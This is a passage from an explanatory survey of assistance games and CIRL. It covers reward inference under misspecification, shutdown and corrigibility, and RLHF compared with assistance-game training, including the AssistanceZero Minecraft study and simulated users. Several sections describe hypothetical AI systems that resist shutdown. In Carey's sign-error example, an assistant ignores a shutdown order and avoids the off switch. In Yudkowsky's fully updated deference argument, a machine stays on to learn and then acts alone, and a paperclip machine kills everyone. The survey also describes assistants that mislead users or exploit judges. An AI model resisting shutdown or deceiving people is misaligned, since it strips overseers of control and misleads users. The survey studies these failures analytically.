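Finally, R might not share the person's goal. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider an AI that sees a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A person wants to guess the bits correctly, while the AI wants the person to guess 1 as often as possible. They prove that if the AI signals in the way that best serves its own goal, the person gets at most 1.5 times as many bits right, on average, as they would without its help. Someone who would average 50 out of 100 alone could average at most 75 with this AI, while an honest assistant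 could bring them to 100. If the bits are independent of each other, the AI's signals don't help at all.

The person in this model knows how the AI chooses its signals and can always ignore them, so the AI can withhold benefits but can't leave the person worse off than with no advice. Someone who simply trusts the AI can end up worse off. If 30 of the 100 bits are 1s, guessing 0 every time gets 70 right, but believing an AI that reports 1 every time gets 30 right.

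A helpful assistant that hides things can look much like a harmful one. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the CUDA assistant, this would have almost no downside, because a note that the list leaves out incompatible versions makes the list more useful. Disclosing the false GPU label would defeat the label's purpose, so that assistant would do better to ask the user.

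## When beliefs are wrong or uncertainty runs out

An assistant needs a prior over θ and a model of human behavior to learn anything from what people say and do. CIRL takes both as given, and most of the results about teaching and deference hold only if both are right.

### What behaviour leaves open

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell recognised in 2000, but this is often harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best plan unchanged. In other cases, more varied evidence shows which reward is right. A man who walks to work through a park may like trees or may just want the shortest route. If his office moves and the park is no longer on the shortest route, an assistant can see whether he still walks through it.

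Some of the remaining ambiguity does matter. A person who always takes the best route shows which route that is, but not whether the second-best is almost as good or far worse, and an assistant needs to know this when the best route closes. People who make occasional mistakes reveal more, because they tend to avoid the serious ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if a person follows the exp(βQ) rule and the assistant's model is exactly right, the person's complete behaviour in a setting reveals how they would rank every possible policy there.

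No assistant will have a complete model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and AI. They expect some ambiguity and error to remain everywhere, except possibly in very narrow domains.

### Preferences or biases

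In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an assistant can't learn both the reward and the human model from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's good sense and biases. The assistant sees only the policy, p(R).

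Suppose Alice picks coffee over tea every morning. Each row of this table explains her choice perfectly:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | She picks what she likes best | Making coffee |
| To avoid coffee | She picks what she likes least | Hiding the coffee |
| Nothing | She acts from habit | Nothing in particular |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She picks whatever pays at once | Leaving her to it |

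The first two rows are opposites. For any planner p, there is a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward as if its sign were flipped. The two sign flips cancel, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

The exp(βQ) rule has the same problem. Suppose tea is worth 0 to Alice. If coffee is worth 2 and β is 1, she picks coffee 88% of the time. If coffee is worth −2 and β is −1, meaning she tends to choose the worse option, she also picks coffee 88% of the time. An assistant that starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely will still think so after watching her choose a thousand times. Watching her in other places doesn't help, because both explanations give the same probabilities for her choices everywhere.

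Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and flipping both signs adds very little code. The explanations in the last two rows of the table may be even simpler than the one in the first, because they only have to reproduce what Alice does, while a realistic account of her would also have to specify which of her actions are mistakes. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer has the shortest program.

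If the assistant assumes nothing about how well people choose, then whatever policy it follows, its loss will be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

Designers usually avoid this by allowing only positive values of β, which assumes that people are at least somewhat better at getting what they want than at avoiding it. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a *normative assumption* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that humans share assumptions that designers could try to build in. Asking Alice about coffee would also help, but only if the assistant assumes that people mostly report their wishes correctly.

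### How small errors grow

A human model that is roughly right may still lead to a reward that is badly wrong. Suppose Alice can stay at home, which is worth 0, or walk to a café and have a coffee one step later. Here are two rewards she might have, with the value of going under two discount factors:

| Walk | Coffee | Value of going if γ = 0.90 | Value of going if γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
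| −179 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

An assistant that assumes γ = 0.90 can't tell the two rewards apart, because both make going to the café worth 1. It may settle on the second reward even if Alice enjoys the walk. If her discount factor is actually 0.89, staying at home scores higher than going under the second reward, which is the opposite of what she wants.

Skalse and Abate prove in their sensitivity paper that such an error is possible in any setting where actions make a difference, however small the mistake about γ. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rewards rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assistant has γ even slightly wrong, the reward it infers can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one under any of the standard human models.

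The same is true of mistakes about how the world works. On a slippery floor, when Alice tries to step right, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal move. Both average 1 per attempted step, so nobody could tell them apart by watching her on that floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, she should go right under the first reward but not under the second.

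A wrong β, by contrast, does no damage if the assistant has seen enough behaviour, since it only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward.

These theorems describe worst cases. Few people would assign a reward of −179 to a walk and 200 to a coffee, and a sensible prior would give that combination little weight. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't among those ruled out. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan with many human biases. Wrong models of the human also led to large errors in the inferred reward in those experiments, but more accurate models reduced them.

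A better model may not be enough, however. Psychologists have found that people discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. In the *hyperbolic* model, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t, where k sets how steeply the weight falls. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

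−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the person buys. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

An assistant that assumes ordinary discounting would have to conclude that this person made a mistake or enjoys buying memberships. Even with the right model, it is unclear whether the assistant should encourage the person to exercise or let them go home. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in any way other than γ^t, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data and a correct human model.

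### People who are still finding out

Unlike the human in CIRL, real people often have to try things to find out whether they like them. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person learning this way in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, and the assistant supplies that option or a different one. The person then finds out how good the supplied option was, but the assistant sees only the requests.

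Suppose Alice is rearranging her desk. A new layout would be better in the long run, but it happens to go badly on the first day, so she goes back to the old one. An assistant designed on the assumption that she knows what she wants will keep setting up the layout she has asked for most often, and she may never try the new one again. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this can get stuck with the worse option forever.

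They also trained assistants to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four options, each of which paid either 0 or 1 per round. The table gives the average change in the total compared with having no assistant:

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
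| Repeats a choice that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Explores almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five, an assistant that assumed people already know what they want was worse than no help. After seeing five choices, it often had a worse estimate of the options than it started with. The small loss with the right model in the last row arose because the training was only approximate.

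In one variant, the assistant could choose an option itself or let the person choose. An assistant that allowed for the person still learning their own tastes first tried every option so the person could find out which were good, then watched what the person picked, and finally used what it had learned. An assistant that assumed the person already knew their own tastes skipped the first stage.

Designers still have to know how people learn. The simulated people in the first row did better with the assistant built for them and worse with every other one. But that assistant also helped all four weaker learners, so an imperfect model of learning can be good enough. Chan and colleagues didn't test any of this on real people.

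### A sign error and a shutdown order

More evidence can usually correct a wrong prior, but Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how such mistakes can make an assistant ignore an order to shut down. (*Corrigibility* means accepting correction, including shutdown.) In Carey's game, the human recommends actions and the assistant decides whether to follow them. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a safe action and a risky one.

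The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the assistant believes the action is worth 2 + 52θ. It doesn't know that such errors are possible.

| | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty assistant | 2 | 54 |

The faulty assistant is still unsure about θ, but it rates the risky action best whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its decision. If the human orders it to shut down halfway through, it treats the order as one of the occasional mistakes that its model of the human allows for.

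The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95%, the average is −1.05, so people would be better off without the assistant.

The theorems about deference don't apply here, because they require the assistant's beliefs about the reward to be correct. Carey notes that an error in the prior could do the same damage as the sign error. The example shows that uncertainty about θ gives no protection against such failures, but it can't show how likely they are, because the 10% is an invented figure.

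Carey's first remedy is to program the assistant to obey shutdown orders whatever it believes. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant starts the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

But the faulty assistant may be able to avoid the situation in which people can order it to shut down. If it can, it will, because it expects a large reward for finishing the risky plan. Offering a large reward for shutting down creates a different problem, since an assistant without the error will then also want to shut down and do nothing useful. A subtler scheme makes the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the assistant would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the assistant's reward, but it fails if avoiding the button brings even a small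 benefit, perhaps because the assistant can use the button's parts for something else.

Carey also finds a gap in the self-test proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which an assistant obeys for a while and checks whether its model explains the orders. Suppose the human always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the assistant's software records both as the same action. The model then predicts every order perfectly and passes the test. Afterwards, whenever the assistant tries to do what the human did, it performs the bad action, so if the good action was shutting down, the assistant will never shut down.

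Carey therefore wants the shutdown mechanism to be a small, separate piece of code that engineers can verify and that works even if the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The assistant would also need some incentive to leave the mechanism in place. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

### Learning first and then not deferring

An assistant can also stop deferring without any programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

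Suppose a powerful machine has three candidates for the goal it should pursue, all equally likely at first. It starts pursuing the first, and its programmers move towards the off switch. The machine takes this as evidence that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. It also believes that people left to themselves will achieve the right goal reasonably well, whichever it is.

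To put numbers on this, say that the machine would score 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and that people would score 60 on their own. Arbital's machine has these options:

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1. Carry on with the first goal | 0 |
| 2. Switch to the second goal | 50 |
| 3. Switch to the third goal | 50 |
| 4. Divide its efforts between the second and third | 50 |
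| 5. Shut down and leave things to people | 60 |

Shutting down is best, and the case for it becomes stronger as the machine considers more goals. If a thousand goals are equally likely, a guess is worth only 0.1, so people don't have to be very capable for shutdown to be the better choice.

Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, which the off-switch game did not include: avoid being shut down, learn from people which goal is right, and pursue it. If the learning lowers the score by 5, this option scores 95.

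If the machine can predict that it will one day know enough to act alone, it has a reason to stay switched on even before it finishes learning.

If designers tried to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can never learn the right goal, Arbital argues, they would also remove its reason to defer. The machine defers because it expects people's behaviour to depend on the right goal, and if their behaviour does depend on it, the machine can learn the goal by watching them. If some doubt remains that no evidence can settle, the machine averages over the remaining possibilities, much as the robot in the paperclip game acted on its mean estimate. From then on, it behaves as if it had one fixed goal.

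None of this hurts people if the machine ends up with the right goal, but the learning process could lead it to a wrong one. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips, and unsure only of the colour. People try to switch it off, and point out that otherwise it will never know their favourite colour. The machine asks them what it is, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Being uncertain and learning from people did not make the machine safe, because it never doubted that they wanted paperclips.

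The AI researcher Richard Ngo concludes that uncertainty is a distraction, because designing a learning rule that arrives at a good goal is another form of the original problem of specifying a good goal.

### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Russell and Yudkowsky both replied to the Astral Codex Ten article. Russell objected that the paperclip machine is "100% certain of a very bad U", where U is the machine's utility function. This could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. Everyone already knew that a machine with a fixed goal resists being switched off, and Russell didn't think the example added much.

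The numbers above support Russell up to a point. If people's real goal is among the machine's candidates, the sixth option also gives *them* 95, while switching the machine off gives them 60. A machine that refused to shut down would then serve them better than they could serve themselves. On this view, people need to fear a prior that leaves out their real goal, and the loss of deference is only a symptom.

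But even if the prior includes the truth, the evidence has to lead the machine to it, which depends on its model of the human. An assistant could consider both possibilities about Alice and coffee and never be able to choose between them. With a wrong model of how she discounts the future, it could assign a reasonable probability to her true tastes at first and then become more and more confident that she has different ones.

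Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the effort, which happens long before it is completely certain. He fears that for any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down, the average of the remaining possibilities will be far from what people value, and a powerful machine that maximises that average will destroy everything they care about.

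They also disagree about how much harm a small error would do. Russell suggested that if the machine had a slightly wrong goal that still gave people 99.9% of the best possible result, they would probably be much better off than on their own. That is true when the error is small as measured by its results, but Skalse and Abate's theorems show that, in the worst case, a small error in the assumptions can lead to a large error in the results.

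Russell answered a complaint like Ngo's in the article, that assistance games only move the problem up a level. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but anyone can write an algorithm that finds it, and Russell counts that as progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But nobody has such a rule yet, and Yudkowsky added that even a perfect one would produce a machine that does what people want without letting them switch it off.

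Another possible reply is that a machine could learn to be corrigible. Most people want to be able to stop a machine, and a reward can depend on whether the machine obeys. Suppose people count a refusal to shut down as a loss of 40. The sixth option then falls from 95 to 55, and shutting down is best again. This preference may also be easier to learn than most, because people express it plainly and often.

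It would still compete with everything else in the reward. If the machine expected to gain 200 by staying on, a loss of 40 wouldn't stop it. And a machine that had misunderstood people's other wishes might have misunderstood this one too, so the wish is a poor safeguard against the errors a shutdown button is meant to catch.

### With misspecification set aside

If the machine's prior includes the truth, its model of people is right and it has enough evidence, much of the dispute about deference disappears. The machine would refuse to shut down only when refusing would leave people better off by their own standards, including any value they place on staying in control. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine with a perfect learning rule would be safe to leave running. But he argues that people want a shutdown button because they can't be sure they have such a rule, and that the rule doesn't provide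 the button.

Researchers still disagree about whether anyone could build the machine at all. Astral Codex Ten reports MIRI's objection that nobody knows how to put uncertainty about human wishes into a system that learns by trial and error. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems may combine it with methods that engineers can program directly. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, includes a traditional search algorithm. Yudkowsky granted that engineers can train systems to pursue clear goals in an artificial world they fully understand. They can also reward a system for what a webcam shows, but they don't know how to give it a goal concerning the actual paperclips in front of the webcam rather than the picture.

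People also disagree about how long a prior has to last. If machines will soon learn everything they can from human behaviour, it matters a great deal where their beliefs end up. If that point is far off, a prior that is good enough for present machines might be useful for years, and researchers could improve it as they learn more about how people choose. For that to work, the study of human behaviour would have to keep up with AI, and developers would have to be willing to build machines that track their own uncertainty, even if less careful machines get more done.

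If a prior really can lead a machine to people's preferences, developers could have a weak system learn them first and inspect the results before giving those preferences to a powerful one. They would catch some errors while they could still switch the weak system off. But the inspection is unlikely to catch everything, so the powerful system would still need some uncertainty of its own.

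## Training assistants in large games and in conversation

Most of the games described so far have only a few possible goals. To make the AI assistants that people use, developers instead train a language model on a huge amount of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and usually finish with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a similar method.

### Rating answers or sharing a goal

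*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, sets out the steps of RLHF. Annotators rank several responses to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these rankings. It usually gives each response a score r and predicts that people will prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so a response that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A limit on how far the language model can change protects its other abilities. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rankings.

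In RLHF, people rate the assistant as outside judges, whereas in an assistance game the reward doesn't depend on anyone's rating. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this difference weakens the assistant's incentive to deceive and changes how it handles uncertainty. When each response has to get a high rating on its own, the assistant has little reason to stay unsure about the user's goal. *CollabLLM* (2025) similarly argues that rewarding single responses gives a model less incentive to ask what the user means.

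Suppose a user asks an assistant for "a short speech for Saturday". An annotator comparing a polished wedding speech with the question "What's the occasion?" may well prefer the speech. In an assistance game, the user and assistant score only if the user ends up with a speech that suits the occasion. If it's a funeral, asking the question lets the assistant write a suitable speech on its next turn.

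Assistance and learning from human feedback are compatible. Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained on the podcast TalkRL that learning from human feedback is a way to *train* a system, while assistance describes what the system does once it is running. Developers could in principle use human feedback to train a system that behaves like a good player of an assistance game.

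### Alice's pie

Shah contrasts assistance with *reward learning*, in which one module infers what the person wants and a separate module then acts on it. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three use the same crust.

Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, and Alice will be home in an hour.

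| Robot's plan | Pie ready after | Chance of the right filling |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start | 2 hours | 1 in 3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 3 hours | Certain |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill it | 2 hours | Certain |

The third plan is the best, but a robot with separate modules can't form it. The plan mixes actions with a question. The robot has to start on the crust because it expects to learn later which filling to use, but the acting module doesn't account for future questions. According to Shah, switching between the two modules doesn't help, because each still plans without the other. If all the communication has to come before all the action, assistance and reward learning are equivalent.

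A robot that plans its learning and its actions together also asks better questions. A household robot built only to learn Alice's reward might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would like to hide if Martians landed. Her answers would give it information about θ, but it would probably never need them. An assistant in Shah's sense asks a question only when the answer could change something it expects to do, so it would not ask about Martians unless a landing seemed likely.

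The robot can also learn without asking. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can get out the mixing bowl straight away. A standard reward learner would watch her bake a whole pie first and help only the next time.

All this describes an ideal assistant. Shah's paper examines whether the best possible player would behave as people want, but leaves open how to build one when exact planning takes too much computation.

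### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues worked on that problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. In their version, a person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint, a transparent image of the finished house, so the blueprint is θ. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

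At each step, a player can do nothing, move, break a block, or place a block of some type. Counting every position and block type separately gives over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. A correct change to the building earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. People built the houses in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some aside for testing.

Houses are predictable enough for an assistant to make sensible guesses. It can help dig the foundation while knowing very little about the plan, but it needs much more specific evidence to put up the final decorations.

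The researchers first held the human model fixed, which turns the game into a single-agent problem with a hidden state. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that plays a game many times and makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't.

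Early in training, the assistant's guesses are mostly wrong. If 30% of its blocks are right, each block earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while standing still earns 0, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building. The assistant could do much better by first learning to predict the house, but PPO has to learn both how to predict and how to act from one noisy total reward, which also depends on what the human does.

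Laidlaw and colleagues tried to improve the assistant by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and adding a training term that encouraged correct placements. The best version built 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding only the assistant's own blocks could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building. With that change, the game is also no longer an assistance game, because the two players don't share a reward.

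### Planning without seeing the blueprint

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the game-playing program Russell mentioned in the dispute about deference. AlphaZero looks ahead by *tree search*, trying out sequences of moves in simulation. The simulation requires the result and score of each move. In the building game, both depend on the hidden blueprint, because it affects the score and guides the person's actions, which partly determine the next state.

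AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict the missing parts. Its neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and has four outputs, or *heads*:

- The policy head suggests promising actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
- The human head predicts the person's next action.

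At each point in the search, the program tries the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Here h is the history up to that point, Q is the average result of trying action a so far, and π is the policy head's probability for a. N(h) is the total number of tries at this point, and N(h, a) is the number of tries of a. The second term favours actions that look promising but have had few tries, and c sets its weight.

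The program then draws a human action from the human head's predictions and works out the new state. It calculates the reward by averaging over the possible houses, using the goal head's probabilities. Placing stone where the network gives stone an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while placing it where the chance is 40% is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. When the search reaches a new state, it uses the value head's estimate for the rest of the game and updates the averages along the path that led there.

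The network's input is the whole history, including the imagined human moves, so its probabilities for the house also change during the search. The assistant can then plan to work on the foundation now and return to the uncertain wall after the person's next few blocks show its material. This is the same kind of plan as making the crust before asking about the filling.

After each batch of play, the researchers train the policy head to match the choices produced by the search, and the value head to match the rewards that followed. The goal head learns from the actual blueprint, and the fourth head learns from the human's actual actions. An extra term reduces the goal head's tendency to fit only the latest houses. Memory was essential, since a version without it contributed nothing.

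The table gives the results on new houses, using a human model that imitates real players. "Human actions" are blocks the simulated human placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers tested it without search, using only the policy head. Search had therefore helped during training, and the advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

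### Choosing a model of the human

An assistant that helps a simulated player might still be useless to real players. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of humans in three ways and compared them.

Two were reinforcement learners trained only to build the house well. One of them approximates the Boltzmann model, the exp(βQ) rule that much of the theory of assistance relies on. Three were trained to imitate people, using 18 recorded sessions with five players. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The last three used piKL, which adds tree search to an imitation model so that it selects actions that earn reward but that a person would also be likely to take.

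The table shows the two reward-based models and the best model of each other kind. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | Built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
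| Imitation and planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build much too fast and predict people's next actions poorly. The imitation model predicts best but builds more slowly than people do, apparently because its small errors add up and lead it into situations its training data didn't cover. The mixed model predicts almost as well and builds at close to human speed.

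The researchers also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the mixed models did best overall and those trained with the reward-based models did worst, so the researchers chose the mixed model that had learned from both kinds of session. The model built faster than people do when planning was given more weight, and more slowly when imitation was.

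This is a practical case of the misspecification problem. Assuming that people are roughly rational makes proofs easier and may do little harm in a simple game. In this larger game, that assumption produced the least helpful assistants, even though the simulated people had exactly the same goals as real players. Eighteen recorded sessions were enough to produce considerably more helpful ones.

### Testing the assistant with people

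The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built like common AI products. The first learned to predict a human player's actions without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. The second started from the first and was then trained to imitate the experienced human helper, as in supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF.

The mixed human model needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 with the predicting assistant, and 241 with the imitating one. With AssistanceZero it needed 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. Being able to predict a person's next action evidently doesn't mean an assistant knows how to complement it.

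Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built one house five times, first alone for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. The researchers balanced the order because people would get better at building the same house. The participants weren't told which assistant they had, or even whether the three differed. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

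| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating assistant | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. Once, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed that response. Given which blueprints are likely, one broken block at the top of a wall is good evidence that the rest of the row is unwanted too.

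The results make it hard to argue that assistance games are only a theoretical device, at least for a game this size. They are weaker evidence on whether assistance games are better than RLHF, because the study has no RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that standard RLHF doesn't fit the game well, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and an annotator would struggle to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The comparison with the imitating assistant is also somewhat uneven. That assistant had only the expert's few recorded sessions to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated human for as long as the researchers liked.

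The goals are much better defined than most human wishes. The blueprint is complete before the first block is placed, it doesn't change, and the person can look at it at any time. The assistant acts without seeing the blueprint, but training uses it to calculate the reward and to teach the goal head, and no equivalent record exists of what real people want.

### Messages as moves

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a plan for training language models the same way. The user and the assistant take turns, each message is an action, and the state is the conversation so far. θ is a task description, drawn from a large collection of things people might want done. Another language model, perhaps with extra training on real conversations, plays the user, who knows the task. At the end, a judge that has also read the task description decides whether the assistant completed the task.

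The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, at least if the tasks were too complex to explain in a message or two. It would also have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge. In a coding version, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then be rewarded for finding bugs the user would never have noticed.

This makes training depend much more on the judge. A judge with knowledge of the task is harder to fool than an annotator who sees only the answer, but an assistant can still learn to exploit the judge's quirks. The examples of interference also showed that an assistant can have reasons to mislead the user along the way, even if the judge evaluates the finished task perfectly.

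Other researchers have built most of the parts of the plan. *CollabLLM*, which slightly predates it, simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible response and rewards the response for its long-term effect. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) pairs an assistant with a simulated user who knows the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. The assistant can ask which meaning is intended, answer directly, or cover several meanings at once. The reward penalizes long final answers and also the number of questions, because without that penalty an assistant might as well ask about everything.

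### What a simulated user is good for

The plan depends on how closely a language model can imitate a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training several copies of a small assistant model (3 billion parameters) in a game very similar to the proposed one. The researchers gave the simulated user an intent extracted from a real conversation, such as having a text rewritten concisely, while the assistant saw only the messages. Two judges that were also given the intent scored the whole conversation, which could run to five exchanges.

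Only the simulated user differed between the copies. The simplest was a language model told to play a user. A second version opened with a real user's first message, and a third also had a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was a model fine-tuned on the user's side of real conversations.

They then tested the assistants on 1,024 real conversations, with a checklist for each and a new set of judges:

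| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| With real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| With personalities as well | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Next, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at a time, choosing the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the simple role-player to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of the time against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-player.

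The first assistant, trained with the role-player, mostly learned how to deal with that simulator. When tested with the role-player, it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and well organised, whereas real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get annoyed. The gap between the assistants widened as conversations went on.

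Increasing the size of the fine-tuned model from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share of satisfied items from 60.7% to 64.8%, but a bigger role-playing model didn't help significantly. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed prompting a model to act as a user, "possibly with additional fine-tuning" on real chats. Given these results, the fine-tuning now looks like the part that matters. The Minecraft study was earlier evidence for this, since the human models that learned from recorded players produced the better assistants.

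The choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where success depends mainly on solving the problem. It mattered most in creative writing, role play and editing. The study with people covered only writing, and it measured which response they liked at each turn, not whether the finished text served its purpose. It therefore can't rule out that some of the gain came from pleasing people.

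Other researchers are making simulated users more difficult or more informative. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains tool-using agents with simulated users who leave out information that the reward depends on. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator privately rate each response from 1 to 5 and note whether the assistant followed instructions before replying to it. That could make the simulator's replies more realistic, but if developers used the ratings as the reward, the assistant would again be earning points by satisfying a rater.

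### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can also play such a game without any training in it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" with much the same elements as the plan above, plus a penalty for making the user read questions, write answers and put up with mistakes. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing them. The assistant asks the question only if that gain exceeds the penalty.

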